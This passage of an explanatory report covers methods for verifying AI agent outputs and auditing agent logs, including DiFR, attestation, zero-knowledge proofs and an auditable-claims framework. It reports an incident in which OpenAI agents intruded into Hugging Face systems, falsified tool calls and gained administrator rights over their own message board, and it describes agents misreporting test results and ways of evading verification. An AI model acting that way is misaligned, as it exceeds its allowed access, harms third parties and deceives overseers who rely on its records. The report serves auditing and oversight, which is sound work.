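Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, address this weakness by also checking how the provider chose each token. In one of their two methods, Token-DiFR, provider and verifier use the same seed. The usual sampling software adds a random number $g_i$, determined by the seed, to the score $\ell_i$ of each token, and picks the token with the highest total:

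$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i,$$

where $T$ is the temperature. The verifier recalculates the totals. If its own choice is $\hat{t}$ and the provider reported $t^*$, the discrepancy is

$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}.$$

The discrepancy is 0 when the tokens match. Suppose the coding agent's model has to complete "tests passed:", and the totals are 3.20 for "39" and 1.50 for "40". If the provider reports "40", the discrepancy is 1.70. If the totals had been 3.20 and 3.19, rounding could easily explain the difference.

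In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched. The verifier averages the discrepancies over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs. Without the seed, it could only check whether the tokens were reasonably probable on average. Karvonen and colleagues found that a provider can defeat that check by adjusting the temperature.

Like TOPLOC, the second method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations, but it compresses them by projecting them onto a few random directions. It sends 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. A provider can make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights in 4 bits instead of 16, or by storing its working memory of the text so far in 8 bits. The table gives the approximate amount of text needed to detect such changes with very few errors.

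| | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed, 4-bit weights | 300 | 2 |
| Tokens needed, 8-bit memory | 1,000 to 5,000 | 4 to 20 |
| Extra data from the provider | none | 0.3 to 7 bytes per token |
| Shared seed needed | yes | no |
| Checks how the provider chose the text | yes | no |

These figures are useful to a customer who suspects that a host always runs a cheaper model. An auditor may instead look for a single altered token, such as "40" in place of "39". Up to 2% of tokens differ in honest runs, so a 1,000-token text may contain 20 harmless mismatches, and an average over the whole text can hide a single false token. A large discrepancy at the crucial number would be suspicious, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that single tokens usually aren't enough for a reliable decision.

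In the closest experiment, the software chose 1% of tokens uniformly at random from the model's 2 or 32 most likely options. Token-DiFR detected this with Llama 3.1 8B. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a simple average of the discrepancies missed the two-token version, but giving more weight to rare, large discrepancies restored good detection.

The verifier also needs the model's weights and the provider's sampling rules. Companies that keep their weights secret can use DiFR on their own servers, but their customers can't. Someone also has to decide which differences an honest provider could produce. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching to another common inference program changed the results about as much as 8-bit memory did, so DiFR left that program out of its main comparison.

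### Trusted chips and mathematical proofs

Hardware attestation avoids repeating the work by relying on the chip that did it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When software loads, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with that key. An outsider compares the signed hash with the hash of the approved software. If the approved software includes the harness and makes the harness sign its record, the outsider also learns which program wrote the record.

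The outsider now has to trust the manufacturer, and anyone who extracts the key from a chip can attest to software that never ran. Haeberlen and colleagues noted in 2007 that this approach detects modified software but requires special hardware, a trusted operating system kernel and an infrastructure for certifying hardware and software. It doesn't reveal mistakes in the approved software.

Zero-knowledge proofs require no trust in the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then computes a proof that these weights produce the claimed output. A verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights, so the method could also work for secret models.

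Generating proofs has been too slow for ordinary use. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one system took about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B. Another, zkLLM, took 986 seconds for the commitment and 803 seconds for the proof with Llama 2 13B. Ong and colleagues instead describe these two figures as the times to generate and to check a proof, and calculate that a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days to prove and 18 to check. If the 986 seconds are for committing to the weights, a provider should need to do that only once per model, which would eliminate the 23 days. The remaining 18 days would still make the method too slow for an agent's daily work. These figures come from systems of 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be faster.

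Such proofs also require developers to translate the model into a restricted form of arithmetic. Ong and colleagues say this lowers the model's quality and prevents providers from using their fastest software.

### What a matching output proves

A successful check with a shared seed shows that this model could have produced this output from this input, but not that this was the only run. An operator could run the coding agent ten times and keep the transcript with the most favourable report. That transcript would pass the check because it is genuine. An operator who also chooses the seed can keep trying seeds until the model writes "all 40 tests pass". The company should therefore set the seed itself before the run. It also needs a way to detect discarded runs, such as the authenticators that PeerReview participants collect from each other.

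A match also doesn't show that the input was genuine. If the harness gives the model a false test result of "40 of 40", the model may report it faithfully, and every replay will confirm the report. PeerReview has the same limitation. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale, which nobody can detect without other stations nearby or a satellite image. For the web shop, the test tool's signed receipt or another test run on the same files could expose the false result.

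A match also doesn't show that a requested action took effect. For the payment of 200 euros, that still takes the payment service's receipt.

A replay won't flag the coding agent's false report as a fault. If the model read "39 of 40" and wrote that all 40 tests pass, the replay will produce the same sentence, and PeerReview defines a fault as a departure from the reference copy. The company would at least learn that the model, not the harness, wrote the sentence. To have the witnesses treat it as a fault, the company could add a rule in ordinary code that the number of passes an agent reports must equal the number in the last test result it received.

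## Auditing one claim against several parties' records

Companies also make general statements about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". This covers many actions, and no single log is enough to check it. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how an auditor could check such a statement, using records they invented for teaching. They haven't tested the method on a real agent.

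In their example, a firm uses an agent to summarise the documents in one folder and email them to people. Three systems keep records:

- The agent writes its own log.
- An authorization server issues permissions, called grants, and logs who approved each one. The firm's identity team runs it.
- A mail gateway delivers every external email and logs the recipient and a hash of each attachment. The firm's IT department runs it.

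### Making the statement checkable

The firm's statement leaves open what counts as approval and which emails it covers. If the firm could decide this after reading the records, it could choose definitions that make the statement come out true. Zhao and colleagues therefore call a claim auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

| Element | In this case |
|---|---|
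| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3: each external email with an attachment needs a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before sending |
| Actions and period | all emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
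| Decision rule | the three verdicts below |

The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. Both requirements come from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. Before accepting a job, an auditor is required to check that the criteria are suitable and that the evidence can be obtained.

The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it allows one grant to cover several documents for the same recipient, so a person may approve a batch instead of each email. Zhao and colleagues defend batch approval because people who have to approve every action may start approving without thinking.

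The decision rule has three possible verdicts:

- *Contradicted:* the records establish that at least one of these emails broke the policy.
- *Supported:* there is evidence that the records include every one of these emails, and each of them met the policy.
- *Undecidable:* neither of these applies. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

### Five states of the evidence

Zhao and colleagues take the claim through five situations, which differ in what the three logs contain:

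| State | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Gateway's log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | not available, only the agent's settings | not available | not available | March claim undecidable |
| B | email 19, with the number of a grant | a person approved this grant for the same recipient and attachment | delivery with the same recipient and attachment | this email met the policy |
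| C | email 23, with a confirmation in the chat window but no grant | complete, with no matching grant | delivery to an external address | this email broke the policy; March claim contradicted |
| D | email 31, with no grant | lost for that hour | holds no approvals | undecidable for this email |
| E | three emails, in a signed hash chain that verifies | no grant for a fourth email | four emails from the agent's account | undecidable for the fourth email |

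In state A, the settings include an approval step, but they can't show whether the agent followed it in March. They do show that the agent is allowed to write to any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer.

The finding in state B is much stronger because three systems separately recorded matching details. The person approved the grant at 10:02:11, the agent sent the email three seconds later, and the gateway delivered it a second after that.

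In State C, there is a confirmation but no grant from the authorization server, which the policy requires. The agent's own software wrote the confirmation, which shows only that somebody or something clicked a button under the user's name. The user may still have wanted to send the email, but no log can show what a person understood or intended, even when a valid grant exists.

In state D, the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage. The grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

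The agent may have sent the fourth email in state E by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell these cases apart.

### Why a signed log can't prove that it is complete

Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem in state E affects any log that only the audited party writes. They make these assumptions:

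1. The agent and its operating team count as one audited party, which keeps its own log and can sign it. This party may leave out an action, but it never records one that it didn't take.
2. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record what passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.
3. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the approval came from the account's owner.

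A "world" is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is sound if it never gives the verdict "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when it is true.

In two possible worlds, the agent sends emails $a$ and $b$ with valid grants. In the second, it also sends $c$ without a grant and leaves $c$ out of its log.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
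|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | $a$, $b$ | $a$, $b$, $c$ |
| Agent's log | $a$, $b$ | $a$, $b$ |
| Claim | true | false |

The hash chain is the same in both worlds because $c$ never enters it. The signature on the latest fingerprint and an outsider's copy of that fingerprint can also be the same. An auditor with only these records must therefore reach the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in world 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in world 1, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

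The argument works for a log of any length. Whenever the claim is true, there is another possible world with the same log in which the agent also sent an email without a grant and didn't record it. So a sound rule that reads only the audited party's records can never support the claim. In state E, no outsider held a copy of the latest fingerprint, so the firm could also have rewritten the whole chain.

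The gateway's log distinguishes the two worlds because it contains two emails in world 1 and three in world 2. This helps only if every external email has to pass through the gateway. If the agent could also use a private webmail account, the auditor would have to consider another world in which the agent sent an email that neither log contains. Zhao and colleagues therefore present an independent record as necessary but not sufficient for support.

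Likewise, if only the agent's software records approvals, those records could be the same even if nobody had approved anything.

The first assumption is generous to the audited party, since the earlier experiments with coding harnesses produced invented entries as well as missing ones. Dropping the assumption doesn't weaken the proof, because letting a party invent entries only adds to the possibilities an auditor must allow for.

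### Refuting a claim and supporting it

A single email is enough to contradict the claim about March, even if the auditor knows nothing about the others. In state C, the gateway shows that email 23 went out, the agent's log shows that the agent sent it, and the server's complete log contains no grant for it. The email broke the policy in every world that fits these records.

However, the auditor does need a complete log of grants, because the violation is the absence of a grant. If the server's log had a gap at the relevant time, email 23 would be undecidable, like email 31. If the policy simply prohibited emails to newspapers, a claim of compliance would be easier to refute, since proof that the agent had sent one would be enough.

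The link between email 23 and the agent comes from the agent's own log. If that entry could be invented, a person using the same account might have sent the email, and the auditor would need better evidence from the gateway.

To support the claim, the auditor has to match every delivery in March to a grant. Suppose there were 500 deliveries and one of them had no grant. An auditor who checked 50 at random would miss it nine times out of ten. Zhao and colleagues leave sampling aside, but it could support a weaker claim, for example that at least 99% of emails had a grant. If 1% of a large number of emails had none, the probability of finding no violation in a random sample of 300 would be about

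$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

Even for this weaker claim, the auditor needs a complete list of emails to sample from. A sample from the agent's own log can't include any emails the agent left out.

### Records that belong to different organisations

All three systems in the example belong to one firm, so a client who distrusts the firm as a whole has little reason to treat its IT department as independent. In the web-shop job, the company, the supplier and the payment service each keep their own records. This makes it harder for one of them to falsify everything, but somebody has to bring the records together.

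Reid and colleagues, whose framework of August 2026 covers agents from different organisations, describe the typical failure as a "broken attribution chain". Each organisation logs its own agents, but nobody can join the logs to reconstruct what happened between them. The framework proposes three remedies:

- *Shared identity:* every agent has a verifiable link to the person or organisation it acts for, which any other participant can check.
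- *A shared log:* the participants can verify that none of the others has altered it.
- *Signed segments:* each organisation signs the record of what its own agents did in its own systems.

A signature commits the organisation to its version of events, which makes that version harder to change later. The two-worlds argument applies to each segment as well, so an auditor has to compare segments to check whether they are complete. The company's order for 200 euros should have a counterpart in the payment service's segment. But the supplier's edits to its test files have no counterpart anywhere, so the supplier could leave them out without creating a mismatch.

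Accurate segments can still leave a dispute open. In one of the framework's examples, a company allows its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The seller can honestly record that the agent had permission when the talks began, and the buyer can honestly record that the limit was lower when the deal closed. To reach a verdict, an auditor needs a rule about which moment counts. Zhao and colleagues' version requires a grant to be valid when the action takes place, which would make this purchase unauthorised but wouldn't settle who has to bear the cost.

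Reid and colleagues also warn that a field such as "authorised" may mean different things in two companies' systems. Suppliers of agent software may adopt incompatible identity systems, and no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them.

### Joining the records of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, two organisations joined their records without such a framework. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack but did not know which model was behind them. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later account in which Hugging Face says it recovered about 17,600 actions, dated 9 to 13 July, from logs on a code sandbox that the agent had used.

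OpenAI's technical report describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face connected an intrusion at Hugging Face to an internal evaluation of OpenAI's models. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the evaluation, but nothing yet linked the alert to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files from a storage account at a third company and contacted Hugging Face again.

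Three details then matched. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the intrusion, and it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that day that its agents were probably involved, and it announced this on 21 July. Hugging Face's first disclosure contained none of the three details, so an outsider couldn't have made the connection from it.

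Shared identity would probably not have helped much here, because it identifies agents that take part under agreed rules, and these agents were not supposed to have any contact with Hugging Face. The investigators instead relied on traces that happened to appear in both companies' records.

Outside researchers published their account on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation. They had two main sources, both from OpenAI:

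- about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used, containing more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions

The researchers could ask for more data, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the sequence. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

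To check how complete the transcripts were, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they captured only a little over 90% of that activity. This is the same kind of comparison as the one between the agent's log and the gateway's, except that both sets of records came from OpenAI. The comparison would not reveal an event missing from both.

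The case also violated two of the assumptions in Zhao and colleagues' proof. Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, so the audited party's records did include actions it hadn't taken. The falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to spot. Agents may also have been able to alter the message board, because by 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it, and OpenAI didn't copy it until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that they materially altered the messages but can't rule it out.

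Several questions stayed open:

- *Other channels:* agents also communicated outside the main message board, and METR had only part of this traffic.
- *Other dates:* OpenAI limited the review to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July as the period.) METR did not examine related activity before or after.
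- *Other targets:* the review did not cover whether agents used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.
- *Errors in the analysis:* the transcripts were so long that METR left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes, and METR expects that it missed some.

Auditors who find no evidence of an event therefore need to word that finding carefully. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction of data in the reviewed logs doesn't show that nothing left Hugging Face's systems. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, that broader claim would be undecidable unless someone could show that the logs covered every way out of those systems.

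### Logging laws and standards

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Under a July 2026 amendment, this requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, which EU safety laws already cover. An agent is high-risk only because of its use or the product it belongs to, so many agents will fall outside the rule.

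Zhao and colleagues object that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A firm could apparently comply by keeping a log that only its agent writes, but such a log can't support the claim about emails.

Technical standards could fill this gap, but the relevant ones were still drafts in September 2026:

| Draft | Body | Status |
|---|---|---|
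| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | IETF, which develops internet standards | first working-group draft, published in September |
| ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems | ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | final draft, at stage 50.20 since 28 August |
| prEN 18229-1, on logging | CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies | "under approval" on 29 September |

Zhao and colleagues could not read the ISO and CEN-CENELEC drafts, so their criticism of current guidance doesn't cover them. They suggest that standards should name a second writer for every type of consequential action and require regular comparison of that writer's record with the agent's. The second record should contain only the details needed for the verdict, because a full copy of every email would create a privacy problem.

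AIMS already requires tamper-evident logs, and it doesn't accept a confirmation in the agent's own interface as authorization. But the seven fields it requires at minimum include the requested action without details such as the recipient. A log with only these fields would show that the agent asked to send an email on 6 March, but not that the email was for the press.
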